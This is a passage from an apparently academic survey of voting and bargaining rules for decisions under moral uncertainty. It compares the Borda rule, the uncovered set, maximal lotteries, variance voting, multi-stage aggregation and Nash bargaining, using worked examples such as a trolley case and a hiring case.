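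The Simpson–Kramer method first selects the option of arming Jane's troops heavily (D). When Jane becomes more confident in thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, the method switches to bombing the factory (B), even though that view ranks B below D. The view ranks C first, so its extra weight increases the margin by which D loses to C. It also reduces the margin by which B loses to A, because the view ranks A last.

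The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet extension sometimes produces a worse result for a voter because another voter with identical preferences joins. For moral theories, this means that every Condorcet extension sometimes violates updating consistency.

The Borda rule first chooses A and then switches to D, which thoroughgoing non-consequentialism prefers. (MacAskill and colleagues give the view a weight of 4 instead of 5 in their second calculation, which reverses the order of B and C but doesn't change the winner.) The rule can never violate the condition. After an update, each option's new total is its old total scaled down, plus a fixed positive multiple of its score from the favoured theory. Scaling preserves the order, and the added amount helps each option against every option that the theory ranks lower.

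The argument applies to rival agents too if bargaining strength replaces credence. Under a Condorcet extension, an agent could get a worse outcome by becoming stronger. Supporters of Condorcet extensions reply that these rules give voters few opportunities to gain by lying. MacAskill and colleagues dismiss this advantage for moral theories, which can't lie, but it matters for rival agents.

### Why the steps between ranks are equal

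Updating consistency rules out some alternatives to the Borda rule, but not all of them. According to MacAskill and colleagues, the only commonly discussed and plausible rules that satisfy it are scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position and add them up. My Favourite Option is a scoring rule that gives one point for first place and none for any other. MacAskill and colleagues exclude it by requiring each position to earn more points than the one below, but a rule that gave 10, 9 and 0 points for first, second and third place would still qualify.

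The case for equal steps comes from a theorem that H. Peyton Young published in 1974. Young proved that the Borda rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Neutrality:** the options' names make no difference. Swapping two names in every ranking swaps them in the result.
- **Faithfulness:** if there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins.
- **Consistency:** if two separate groups would each choose the same option, they also choose it when they vote together.
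- **Cancellation:** if every pairwise vote is a tie, all the options tie.

A morally uncertain person can treat each percentage point of credence as a voter. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, calls consistency a very strong condition. Young showed in 1975 that a rule for ranking options must be a scoring rule if it satisfies consistency and treats all voters alike and all options alike.

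Cancellation then requires the drop in points from first place to second to equal the drop from second to third. Suppose a person has 50% credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C and 50% in one that ranks them in reverse. Every pairwise vote is 50–50, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. If first, second and third place earn p, q and r points, A and C each get (p + r)/2 and B gets q. All three tie only if q is halfway between p and r.

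The condition refers only to pairwise votes, so it can apply even to an agent whose preferences are intransitive. Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, proved a similar theorem without requiring each voter's preferences to be transitive. They kept the conditions of neutrality, consistency and cancellation, and added monotonicity.

Someone might reject cancellation because B looks like the better choice in the 50–50 case, where both theories rank it at least second. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this preference is the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion. They favour risk neutrality when theories provide comparable numbers, so they think risk neutrality should also be the default for rankings.

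This answer is weaker than it looks. For theories with numbers, being risk-neutral means averaging the numbers. A ranking has nothing to average until someone decides how far B is from the top, and the Borda rule puts it halfway between top and bottom. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, one theory scores A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 90 and 100. Both place B nine tenths of the way up their own scale, yet with equal credences all three options tie under the Borda rule. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't use the rule for theories that have such numbers, because it throws information away.

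In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) objects that the Borda rule doesn't fully respect merely ordinal theories either. He considers the equal steps between ranks arbitrary unless "hidden" cardinal values underlie the rankings.

Young's theorem partly answers this by deriving the equal steps from conditions that don't mention distances, so anyone who rejects the steps must also reject at least one of the conditions. The points can also be read as counts of votes in pairwise contests, not amounts of value. On this reading, the retrial's 134 points and conviction's 70 don't imply that the retrial is almost twice as good.

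But the theorem doesn't explain why votes against a third option should affect the choice between two others. Suppose one theory ranks A above C above B, and another ranks B above A above C. In a direct contest between A and B, each theory has one vote. The Borda rule gives the first theory's preference twice the weight of the second's, because the first theory ranks C between A and B. A critic who thinks an ordinal theory can't justify giving a preference double weight has no reason to accept all four conditions.

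### Splitting one option into two

The Borda rule's result also depends on how a person divides up the options. In an example that MacAskill and colleagues credit to the philosopher Graham Oddie, Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing (A), flip a switch that diverts the train to another track, where it kills one person (B), or push a large man onto the track, which kills him but stops the train (C). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks B above C above A; 30% in a simple Kantianism, which ranks A first and ties B and C; and 30% in a sophisticated Kantianism, which ranks A above B above C.

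Now suppose Sophie can flip the switch left or right with the same effect, and she lists these as two options.

| Option | Score with one switch option | Score with two switch options |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | **60** |
| Flip the switch | **50** | 50 for each direction |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 |

Under the Borda rule, Sophie should flip the switch if it can be flipped only to the left, but she should do nothing and let five people die if it can also be flipped to the right. The added option ranks below doing nothing in the Kantian theories, which have 60% of her credence, and above it in utilitarianism, which has 40%. Doing nothing therefore gains a net 20 points. Flipping the switch to the left gains none, because every theory considers the two flips equally good.

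MacAskill and colleagues fix the rule by adding a measure, which gives every option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. An option's score under a theory is the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If Sophie's three options each have size 1/3, the weighted scores are about 13.3 for doing nothing, 16.7 for flipping the switch and −30 for pushing the man. Splitting the switch option also splits its size, perhaps into 1/6 and 1/6, and leaves all these scores unchanged.

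The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options. If the options below A have sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total size is 1/2, so A still has a definite score. An option's size represents how much of the space of possible actions it takes up, not the probability that Sophie will choose it.

The repair works however unequal the sizes are, but Sophie still has to know them. If pushing the man has size c, doing nothing leads flipping the switch by 20 − 70c points, so she should flip the switch if c is above 2/7 and do nothing if it is below. The choice between these two options therefore depends on the size of pushing the man, which comes last. The original reversal happened because treating all listed options as equal in size makes c 1/3 when there are three of them, which is above 2/7, and 1/4 when there are four, which is below it.

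Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the result. If size reflected the number of physically different ways to carry out an action, a longer railing would give Sophie more places from which to push the man, and might change whether she ought to flip the switch. Tarsney prefers a rule that uses pairwise majorities and mostly avoids the updating problem.

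MacAskill and colleagues don't say how to find the sizes, which is awkward because they reject My Favourite Theory partly for depending on how people count theories. They treat the two cases differently because, they say, a measure solves the problem for options, but they see no way to use one for theories. If Tarsney is right about measures, the Borda rule has a similar defect. Rival agents would also have to agree on the sizes before they could vote, and each would want sizes that favoured its own preferred outcome.

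### Removing an option that was losing

Contraction consistency requires that a choice stay the same when only losing options disappear. The Borda rule violates this in the hiring case. Under the rule, the manager should hire C, but if A withdraws, he should hire B instead, because B beats C by 60 to 40.

MacAskill and colleagues find the objection reasonable but not decisive. They doubt that someone could exploit such a person over a series of choices and, as before, they dismiss worries about tactical voting.

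In the hiring case, the objection also applies to any other rule that follows the majority when only two options remain. If the rule chooses A, then A loses to C once B is removed. If it chooses B, then B loses to A once C is removed.

One way to keep scores from changing when an option becomes unavailable is to score every option against all conceivable options, instead of only the available ones. MacAskill and colleagues call this the Broad version of the rule and the usual one the Narrow version. They tentatively prefer the Narrow version, mainly because nobody could work out where an option ranks among all conceivable options.

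The Broad version can also give strange results. Suppose A and B are the only available options, and a person has 90% credence in a theory that ranks A immediately above B. The other 10% is in a theory that ranks B above A, with 20 other conceivable options between them. A gains 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points over B from the first theory, and B gains 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 points over A from the second. B wins, although the person is 90% sure that A is better.

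The dependence on other options can be useful for the two opposed agents. If we add an option D that both rank just below B, agent 1 ranks A > B > D > C and agent 2 ranks C > B > D > A. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are 1.8 for A, 2 for B, 1.2 for C and 1 for D. B now wins, although both agents rank D below B and neither has changed its ranking of A, B and C.

Adding more options like D raises B's score from both agents. With eight of them, A gets 6 points, B gets 9 and C gets 4. Dividing by ten gives 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the same weighted sums the options would get if each agent had a cardinal scale and scored B at 0.9. The original rankings didn't include that 0.9. It comes from the list of options, so whoever writes the list can influence how well the compromise scores.

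### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Maskin argues that this sensitivity to other options, which Arrow's independence condition forbids, is partly a strength. He thinks the good reason for the condition is to prevent spoilers, candidates who take first-place votes from another candidate and so make that candidate lose.

His example comes from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Trump wins under plurality voting, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win, even though nobody would have changed their mind about whether Kasich is better than Trump.

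But Arrow's condition also rules out cases without a spoiler. Let 45% of voters rank x above z above y, and let 55% rank y above x above z. The Borda totals are 145 for x, 110 for y and 45 for z, so x wins. Now suppose the 45% instead rank x above y above z. The total for y rises to 155, and y wins. This violates Arrow's condition, even though z never took a first-place vote from x or y. Maskin suggests that by placing z between x and y, the 45% had given some evidence that they much preferred x to y.

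He therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the group's order of x and y may depend only on which of the two each voter prefers and how many options the voter places between them. It still excludes plurality voting, because Rubio's supporters never ranked him between Kasich and Trump, and it excludes runoff voting for a similar reason. The Borda rule satisfies the condition, because the difference between two options' scores in a ranking depends only on their order and the number of options between them.

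Maskin proved that the Borda rule is the only method of producing a group ranking that meets this condition and six others:

1. It works for every combination of rankings without ties.
2. It treats all voters alike.
3. It treats all options alike.
4. An option that rises in some voters' rankings doesn't fall in the group's, and a rise past a rival breaks a tie with that rival.
5. If separate groups of voters all arrive at the same ranking, without ties, its top option remains on top when the groups combine.
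6. A strict lead survives any sufficiently small change in the voters' preferences.

The fifth condition is much weaker than Young's consistency, and Maskin knows of no rule in practical use that violates it. Most standard rules meet all six, so his version of independence distinguishes the Borda rule from them.

The hiring case shows how the proof works when the rankings form a cycle. If the manager has a third of his credence in each view, the case is symmetrical. A rule that ranked A above B would then also have to rank B above C and C above A, which is impossible, so all three applicants tie.

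Two of the views place A immediately above B, and the third places B above A with C in between. Under Maskin's condition, the order of A and B depends only on how much credence each of these two placements has. A and B therefore tie whenever the first two views have two thirds of the credence between them, however they divide it. A ranks higher if those views have more than two thirds, and here they have 70%. By the same reasoning, C ranks above A, because the views that place C immediately above A also have 70%. The views that place B immediately above C have only 60%, which is less than two thirds, so C ranks above B. The result is C, then A, then B, which matches the Borda ranking.

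The two-thirds threshold also reflects equal steps between ranks, since two voters who rank A one place above B exactly balance one voter who ranks B two places above A. Maskin notes that none of his conditions directly involves comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and that the comparison follows only from the conditions together.

His proof assumes a continuum of voters, which suits credences, because a person can divide them as finely as they like, but doesn't suit a small group of agents. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finitely many voters by also requiring that small changes in preferences not have too large an effect. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, examines other rules that become possible under the weaker independence condition. Maskin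 credits Gendler with a rule for three options that violates only the fifth of the six conditions above, so the theorem needs that condition.

Maskin's argument about strength of preference gives equal steps some further support, but only for certain agents. Suppose an observer knows each voter's ranking but not their utilities, and had no prior reason to expect one option to have a higher utility than another. Maskin shows that the observer should expect a larger gap between a voter's utilities for x and y when the voter ranks z between them. If the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their expected values from highest to lowest are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The expected gap is 1/4 between neighbours and 1/2 between the top and the bottom, which matches the Borda rule's equal steps. Other distributions can produce unequal steps, so an observer who doesn't know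 the distribution can infer only that the expected gap is larger when z is ranked between x and y.

The observer assumes that every voter has utilities that their ranking doesn't show. Tarsney says the Borda rule needs this assumption, and it is plausible for many agents. Maskin points out that offering people a choice can test their ranking but not how strongly they prefer one option to another. Lotteries reveal attitudes to risk, which he regards as different from strength of preference. People asked for numbers also have a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two options. If agents have utilities that nobody can verify, the Borda rule is a reasonable estimate of what a weighted sum would choose, but if an agent has only a ranking, there is no true sum to estimate.

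## Other rules for rankings, incomplete rankings and mixed kinds of value

The Borda rule's result can change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Three other rules also need only rankings but depend less on the list of options. All three start from pairwise majority votes but differ in how they handle cycles.

### The uncovered set

Tarsney would replace the Borda rule with the political scientist Richard McKelvey's version of the uncovered set. Option A covers option B if A beats B in a pairwise vote, beats everything B beats, and at least ties with everything B ties with. The rule permits every option that no other option covers. A Condorcet winner covers all its rivals, so when there is one, the rule permits only that option.

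In the hiring case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A doesn't cover B, because B beats C and A doesn't. The same goes for the other pairs, so the rule permits all three applicants and the manager must choose among them some other way.

With more options, the rule can exclude some even when there is a cycle. For Jane, the military commander, bombing the hospital (A) beats bombing the factory (B), B beats arming her troops heavily (D), and D beats A. Setting out moderately armed (C) beats only D. B covers C because it beats both C and D, the only option C beats. The rule therefore excludes C, and Jane may choose A, B or D.

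Clones cause no trouble for the uncovered set, because a clone wins and loses the same votes against each of the other options as the original does. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) lists several variants of the uncovered set among the rules that pass a strict test for clones. In Sophie's trolley case, doing nothing beats both flipping the switch and pushing the man by 60 to 40. The uncovered set therefore contains only doing nothing, however many ways the switch can move, even though doing nothing lets five people die.

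The rule mostly avoids MacAskill and colleagues' objection that a theory can lose by gaining credence. An exception arises if the manager moves 20% of his credence to a fourth view, which ranks A above C above B, and scales back the other three in proportion. C then beats A by 56 to 44 and B by 52 to 48, so the rule permits only C. The fourth view's favourite, A, was permissible before this change and no longer is. The harm is limited, since the view's worst option, B, is no longer permissible either.

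### Maximal lotteries

A second rule, the maximal lottery, gives the manager odds for breaking the cycle at random. The odds come from a game in which two players each secretly name an applicant, and the player whose applicant wins the pairwise vote collects the margin of victory from the other. The margins are 40 points for A over B, 20 for B over C and 40 for C over A. Every fixed choice loses to some reply, as in rock paper scissors. But a theorem von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that some random mixture of choices never loses on average, whatever the other player names, and the manager uses the odds in that mixture.

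Here it gives A a 20% chance and B and C 40% each. Against an opponent who names A, the average result is 0.4 × (−40) + 0.4 × 40 = 0, and the opponent does no better by naming B or C. In any cycle of three, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. B's chance is high because C beats A by a large margin, even though B comes last under the Borda rule.

Peter Fishburn proposed the rule in 1984. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that it is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies population-consistency, composition-consistency and some technical conditions. Population-consistency requires that if two groups would each accept a lottery, they would also accept it after merging. It is weaker than the consistency condition in Young's theorem about the Borda rule. Composition-consistency requires that adding clones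 of an option leave the other options' chances unchanged, and that the clones divide the original's chance in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

Suppose a new applicant is almost identical to B, and the manager gives 60% credence to views that rank B above the new applicant. B still has a 40% chance, the new applicant has none, and the chances of A and C don't change.

No rule that avoids lotteries can both meet the first condition and handle clones. The Borda rule meets the first condition but fails with clones, and the uncovered set does the reverse. The original theorem described an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking, but Brandl and Brandt extended it to finite numbers of voters, so it can apply to a small group of agents. It still requires an unlimited supply of possible options.

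Linear programming finds an exact maximal lottery efficiently, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting methods to comparing AI agents. The rule leaves less to chance than the moral parliament's lottery because it randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which it gave a positive chance to fewer than four on average. They add that the probabilities can serve as shares of a budget or of time, so agents who dislike gambling could divide resources 20–40–40 instead.

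But minorities lose the protection that proportional chances voting gives them. A party with 49% of the votes has no chance of getting its favourite against a party with 51%.

### The plurality-weighted Borda rule

The Borda rule gives equal weight to all of an option's pairwise results. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, instead weights each result by the share of voters who rank the other option first. An option's score is then the probability that one randomly drawn voter prefers it to the favourite of a second randomly drawn voter. If the option is itself that favourite, the draw counts as half a point.

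In the hiring case, A gets first place from 30% of the credence, B from 30% and C from 40%. C gets 70% of the vote against A and 40% against B, so its score is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.53. A and B each score 0.48, so the manager should hire C. Unlike the other two rules, this one usually picks a single winner from a cycle.

*Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) illustrates the effect of the new weights with an example. Suppose 99% of voters rank *a* first, *b* second and a hundred other options below them. The remaining 1% rank *b* first, then the hundred others, and *a* last. The presence of the hundred other options makes *b* the Borda winner. But nobody ranks any of those options first, so Nehring's rule gives them no weight, and *a* wins easily.

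The rule has odd results of its own. Suppose 51% of voters rank *a* > *b* > *c*, 29% rank *b* > *c* > *a*, and 20% rank *c* > *b* > *a*. A majority ranks *a* first, yet *b* wins, because it loses narrowly to *a* and beats *c* by 80 to 20. If *c* withdraws, *a* wins, even though *b* and *c* are clones, since every voter ranks them next to each other. Nehring guarantees protection only against clones that tie with one another. If the 20% instead move *b* up to first place, *c* is no longer any voter's favourite and loses its weight, so *b* loses the election by gaining support. Nehring accepts this, arguing that a change in the voters' favourites may reasonably change which comparisons are informative.

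We can use Jane's decision to compare all the rules so far. She becomes more confident in thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, which ranks C > D > B > A.

| Rule | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson–Kramer | D | B |
| Borda | A | D |
| Uncovered set | A, B or D | A, C or D |
| Maximal lottery | A 1/7, B 3/7, D 3/7 | B 4/7, C 1/7, D 2/7 |
| Plurality-weighted Borda | D | C |

Only the Simpson–Kramer method clearly gives a worse result by the ranking of the view that gained credence. By that ranking, the second lottery dominates the first, because the chance of C rises from zero to 1/7, the chance of C or D stays at 3/7, and the chance of A falls to zero. This is a single case, but it shows that Jane can elect Condorcet winners without the reversal that MacAskill and colleagues cited as an objection to such rules.

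None of the three rules leads agents 1 and 2, who have opposite rankings, to a compromise. Agent 1 has more weight, so its favourite wins under all three. Padding the list with extra options could make the compromise win under the Borda rule, but it would not change the result under these rules.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

All these rules assume that each agent can rank every pair of options, but some agents can't. A theory might hold that saving a great painting is neither better nor worse than saving a rare species, without holding that the two are equally good. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the painting would make saving it the better option, but if they are incomparable, saving the improved painting might still be neither better nor worse.

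The obvious extension of the Borda rule, which leaves incomparable options out of the count, wrongly treats a missing comparison as a tie. Suppose the options are three versions of one project, A, A′ and A″, each slightly worse than the one before, and a different project B. The first theory can't compare B with any version of A.

| Option | Theory 1 (60%): A > A′ > A″, B unranked | Theory 2 (40%): B > A > A′ > A″ | Weighted total |
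|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | **1.6** |
| A′ | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| A″ | −2 | −3 | −2.4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

A wins, although no theory ranks it above B and one ranks it below B. Its lead comes entirely from the inclusion of inferior versions of A. Another possible fix is to average A's score over all the complete rankings that fit the first theory, with B in each of the four possible places. This makes the problem worse, because A's score under that theory rises to 2.5 while B's stays at zero.

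Approval voting works better here. Each theory approves every option that it doesn't rank below another, and the option whose supporters have the highest total credence wins. The first theory approves A and B, and the second approves only B, so B wins by 100% to 60%. A theory that can't compare any of the options approves them all, so the other theories decide the result, which seems right.

But an approval ballot ignores how a theory ranks the options it doesn't approve. If each theory approves only its best options, approval voting is the same as My Favourite Option. Julia, the judge, would then convict a man she believes is innocent, and Agents 1 and 2 would get A. If each theory approved its top two options, the retrial would have 100% approval, and Agents 1 and 2 would get their compromise. A ranking doesn't show which options are good enough, so approval voting reaches compromises only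 if the agents also have a standard of acceptability.

### Giving cardinal agents an equal say

Other agents supply scores as well as a ranking. When the scores of different cardinal theories lack a common unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting. We subtract a theory's average score from each of its scores and divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread, so that every theory's scores have the same spread. We then add up the scores for each option, weighted by our credence in each theory.

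Suppose one theory scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 90 and 100. The Borda rule produces a three-way tie. Rescaling each theory's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 breaks the tie. The first theory's scores become about 0.8, 0.6 and −1.4 and the second's about −1.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so B wins clearly.

An older proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart gives every theory the same best and worst scores, as Tomasik's 0 to 100 scale does. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort options into two groups. In their example, someone has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst option is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save this person's family. Giving both theories the same range makes the lie as bad under the first theory as the agony is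 under the second, so under Lockhart's proposal the person must tell the truth.

The imbalance can be seen in the spread of scores. Suppose two theories each score 100 options from 0 to 1. If the first scores half the options at 0 and half at 1, its standard deviation is 0.5. If the second scores 98 options at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1, its standard deviation is about 0.07. Variance voting therefore multiplies the second theory's scores by about seven relative to the first's.

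MacAskill and colleagues offer two arguments, based on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt, that theories have equal influence when their scores are equally spread out. The first is geometric. A theory's scores for *n* options are the coordinates of a point in *n* dimensions. Theories that score every option the same have no influence, and their points form a diagonal line. MacAskill and colleagues propose measuring a theory's influence by its distance from that line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. For example, a theory that scores two options at −4 and 1 is five times as far from the line as one that scores them at 3 and 4.

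The second argument is based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how a person divides the rest of their credence. A little extra credence in a theory will sometimes change the decision, and we can use the theory's own scores to measure how much better the new choice is. Theories have equal voting power if the same small increase in credence produces the same expected improvement for each of them. When we measure the improvement on the rescaled scores, only scaling the theories to equal variance gives them equal voting power.

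Both arguments define influence over a whole set of options, but an agent may care about only part of that set. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, points out that variance voting reduces a theory's influence over other choices if it gives an extreme score to an option that nobody wants. Suppose agent 1, with weight 0.4, scores A, B and D at 1, 0 and −1, and agent 2, with weight 0.6, scores them at 0, 1 and −1,000. Both rank D last. After rescaling and weighting, agent 2's preference for B over A counts for about 0.001 and agent 1's opposite preference for 0.49, so A wins. If D is war, agent 2 loses almost all its influence over the choice between peaceful outcomes because it scores war so low.

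Like the Borda rule, the method needs a measure of the options' sizes, because otherwise splitting an option can change the theories' relative influence. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, two theories both have a variance of 54 over four options. When the decision-maker splits one option in two, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence.

### Putting rankings on the same scale

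MacAskill and colleagues propose a one-step procedure, based on variance voting, for combining cardinal agents with ordinal ones. It gives each ordinal theory Borda scores, rescales these to the same variance as the cardinal theories' scores, and adds all the scores together.

Suppose agent 1 now has cardinal utilities and scores B at 0.9, while agent 2 still has only a ranking.

| Option | Agent 1's score | Rescaled | Agent 2's Borda score | Rescaled | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
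|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.82 | −2 | −1.22 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | **0.36** |
| C | 0 | −1.41 | 2 | 1.22 | −0.36 |

The compromise wins, but A would win if agent 1 scored B below about 0.66. So the procedure responds to the strength of agent 1's preferences, which no rule that uses only rankings can do. But it still has to assume that B lies exactly halfway between agent 2's best and worst outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues say that the rescaled Borda scores don't represent choiceworthiness, and that using them may be the right way to handle the uncertainty.

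Tarsney calls this approach structural enrichment, because it adds structure that a theory lacks, and describes it as "making things up". The additions can have large effects. Suppose ten ordinal theories rank a million options and agree that only the first hundred are serious candidates. Nine of them also rank all the bad options in detail, while the tenth, with 1% of the credence, treats the bad options as equally bad and so gives them all the same Borda score. Rescaling then magnifies the tenth theory's preferences among the good options, and its favourite wins.

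Enrichment is also hard to extend to other kinds of theory. Tarsney lists theories with infinite values, theories with several dimensions of value, the first of which always takes priority, and theories that only sort actions into permissible and impermissible. It is unclear what a Borda score would be for all of these.

### Discarding information, or combining it in stages

Tarsney surveys eight responses to this diversity. Two avoid combining theories by having a person act either on the true theory, even without knowing which it is, or on the one they find most likely. Three others combine only theories of the same kind. For example, a person might ignore every theory that lacks cardinal values. Between rival agents, this would exclude the ordinal agent from the deal. The remaining three are enrichment, depletion and aggregation in several stages.

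Depletion keeps only the information that all theories provide. Tarsney suggests that this may be just a division of options into permissible and impermissible, since a theory must at least specify what people may do. Approval voting requires only this division, so it can be applied to a wide range of theories.

Tarsney's first objection is that depletion ignores differences in stakes even when a person can compare them. For example, Alice has 49% credence in a theory on which only pleasure matters, and which favours option 2 by 1 unit. She has another 49% in a theory on which beauty matters too, and which favours option 1 by 100 of the same units. Her remaining 2% is in an ordinal theory that ranks option 2 higher. Under depletion, she must choose option 2, by 51% to 49%.

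The losses can add up until every theory is worse off. Suppose three cardinal theories have equal credence and Alice faces three choices. In each choice, the first option gives two theories 1 unit each, and the second gives the remaining theory, a different one each time, 10 units. A majority picks the first option every time, so each theory ends up with 2 units. Picking the second option every time would have given each theory 10.

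Multi-stage aggregation is meant to use all the information that theories provide without assuming any that they don't. Tarsney's preferred version has two stages. The first combines theories suited to the same method, so cardinal theories with a common unit go into a weighted sum. Each group then enters a final vote as a single theory with its members' total credence, alongside the theories that provide less information.

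In Tarsney's example, Betty is on a rooftop with a bazooka. Carl's truck has lost its brakes and will kill five people unless she blows it up. Doing so would kill Carl and destroy the priceless artworks he is carrying.

| Theory | Credence | Kill Carl | Don't kill Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure matters | 30% | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and beauty matter | 30% | −230 | −100 |
| Duty to stop innocent threats | 25% | Permissible | Impermissible |
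| Duty not to kill them | 15% | Impermissible | Permissible |

If all four theories vote separately, killing Carl wins by 55 to 45. If Betty first combines the two theories that assign numerical values, the totals are 0.3 × (−30) + 0.3 × (−230) = −78 for killing him and −60 for sparing him. The pair then votes for sparing him with its combined 60% of the credence, and that option wins by 75 to 25.

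A different grouping reverses the result again. If the first vote is between the pleasure theory and the two theories of duty, killing Carl wins by 55 to 15. The group's full 70% then counts towards killing Carl in the vote against the remaining theory, so that option wins. The theories and credences haven't changed, so the order of aggregation alone decides whether Carl dies. Tarsney answers that grouping theories by the method that suits them isn't arbitrary. That rules out this grouping, but people still have to agree on which method suits which theory.

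For agents 1 and 2, the two-stage method has nothing to combine in its first stage. The final vote then does not use agent 1's utilities, so A wins 60 to 40 whether agent 1 scores B at 0.9 or 0.1. The one-step procedure can find the compromise only because it uses a made-up number for agent 2.

MacAskill and colleagues reject multi-stage methods because they violate updating consistency. In their example, an ordinal theory with 4/9 of the credence ranks A > B > C. Of two comparable cardinal theories, one has 2/9 of the credence and scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and the other has 3/9 and scores them at 0, 10 and 20. A multi-stage method first combines the cardinal theories, which together rank C first, so C wins by 5/9 to 4/9. If the person then rejects the theory with 2/9, the ordinal theory's share rises to 4/7 and A wins, even though the rejected theory also ranked A first. The one-step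 procedure chooses A in both cases.

Tarsney replies that the one-step procedure has the same defect in other cases. Suppose two theories share a common unit, have 30% and 40% of the credence, and both rank A above B. The first also assigns C a value of minus a billion. A third theory, which does not share the unit, has the other 30% and ranks B above A. The minus a billion inflates the joint variance of the first two theories, so rescaling leaves them almost no influence on the choice between A and B, and B wins. If the person then rejects the first theory, the inflated variance disappears and A wins by 4/7 to 3/7. Tarsney concludes that probably no plausible method can satisfy the condition, and tentatively defends multi-stage aggregation as the least bad of the three approaches.

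## Bargaining solutions, with and without cardinal utilities

Bargaining theory starts with what each party would get without a deal, which none of the voting rules uses. The mathematician John Nash published the theory's best-known formula in 1950, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapted it to moral uncertainty. In their model, a person's moral theories bargain over what the person will do, and each theory's bargaining power is the person's credence in it.

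### Multiplying gains instead of adding scores

A bargaining problem has two parts. One is the set of utilities that the possible agreements would give the parties. The other is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A party's gain from an agreement is its utility minus its utility at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt first raise each gain to the power of the party's weight. If the weights are p and 1 − p, the solution maximises

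(u₁ − d₁)ᵖ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. An agreement can also be a lottery over several options, in which case u₁ and u₂ are averages.

In one of their examples, option A gives the two parties utilities of 1 and 0, C gives them 0 and 1, and the compromise option B gives them 0.7 each. Both get 0 if they disagree. A and C each leave one party with no gain, so their products are zero. B's product is 0.7 whatever the weights are.

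The only lotteries that might beat B are those that mix it with A or C. If A replaces B with a small probability t, party 1's gain rises from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.3t and party 2's falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.7t. Proportionally, party 1's gain rises by 3t/7 and party 2's falls by t. Because the weights p and 1 − p are exponents, the product grows only if p × 3/7 exceeds 1 − p, which means p must be above 0.7. By the same reasoning, mixing in C helps only if p is below 0.3. When p is between 0.3 and 0.7, B alone gives the largest product.

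A weighted sum also picks B over the same range, but the two methods differ outside it. At p = 0.8, the sum picks A, and party 2 gets nothing. The product is largest for a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B, which is worth 0.8 to party 1 and about 0.47 to party 2.

The same thing happens with agents 1 and 2, who have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. When both score their compromise at only 0.1, the weighted sum picks A, and agent 2 would rather fight. If 0 is again the disagreement point, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, which are the same odds as in their war but without the damage.

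Nash derived the formula for equal weights from four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues summarise:

- **Scale invariance:** changing the unit or zero point of a party's utilities makes no difference to the agreement.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other feasible agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- **Symmetry:** parties with identical utilities and disagreement points get the same.
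- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing an agreement that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Scale invariance means that the parties' scores need no common unit. If we double all of agent 2's scores, every product grows by the same factor, 2^0.4, so the best agreement stays the best. Splitting a theory into identical versions also makes no difference, because the exponents add. A theory with 50% credence contributes as much to the product as two copies with 30% and 20%, so the method avoids a problem that undermines My Favourite Theory.

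### What theories get if they disagree

Two companies usually know what will happen if their talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no such fact about theories in one person's mind, so they suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the method give good advice. They consider three kinds:

- **Anti-utopia:** each theory gets the worst result, by its own standards, that any available option would produce.
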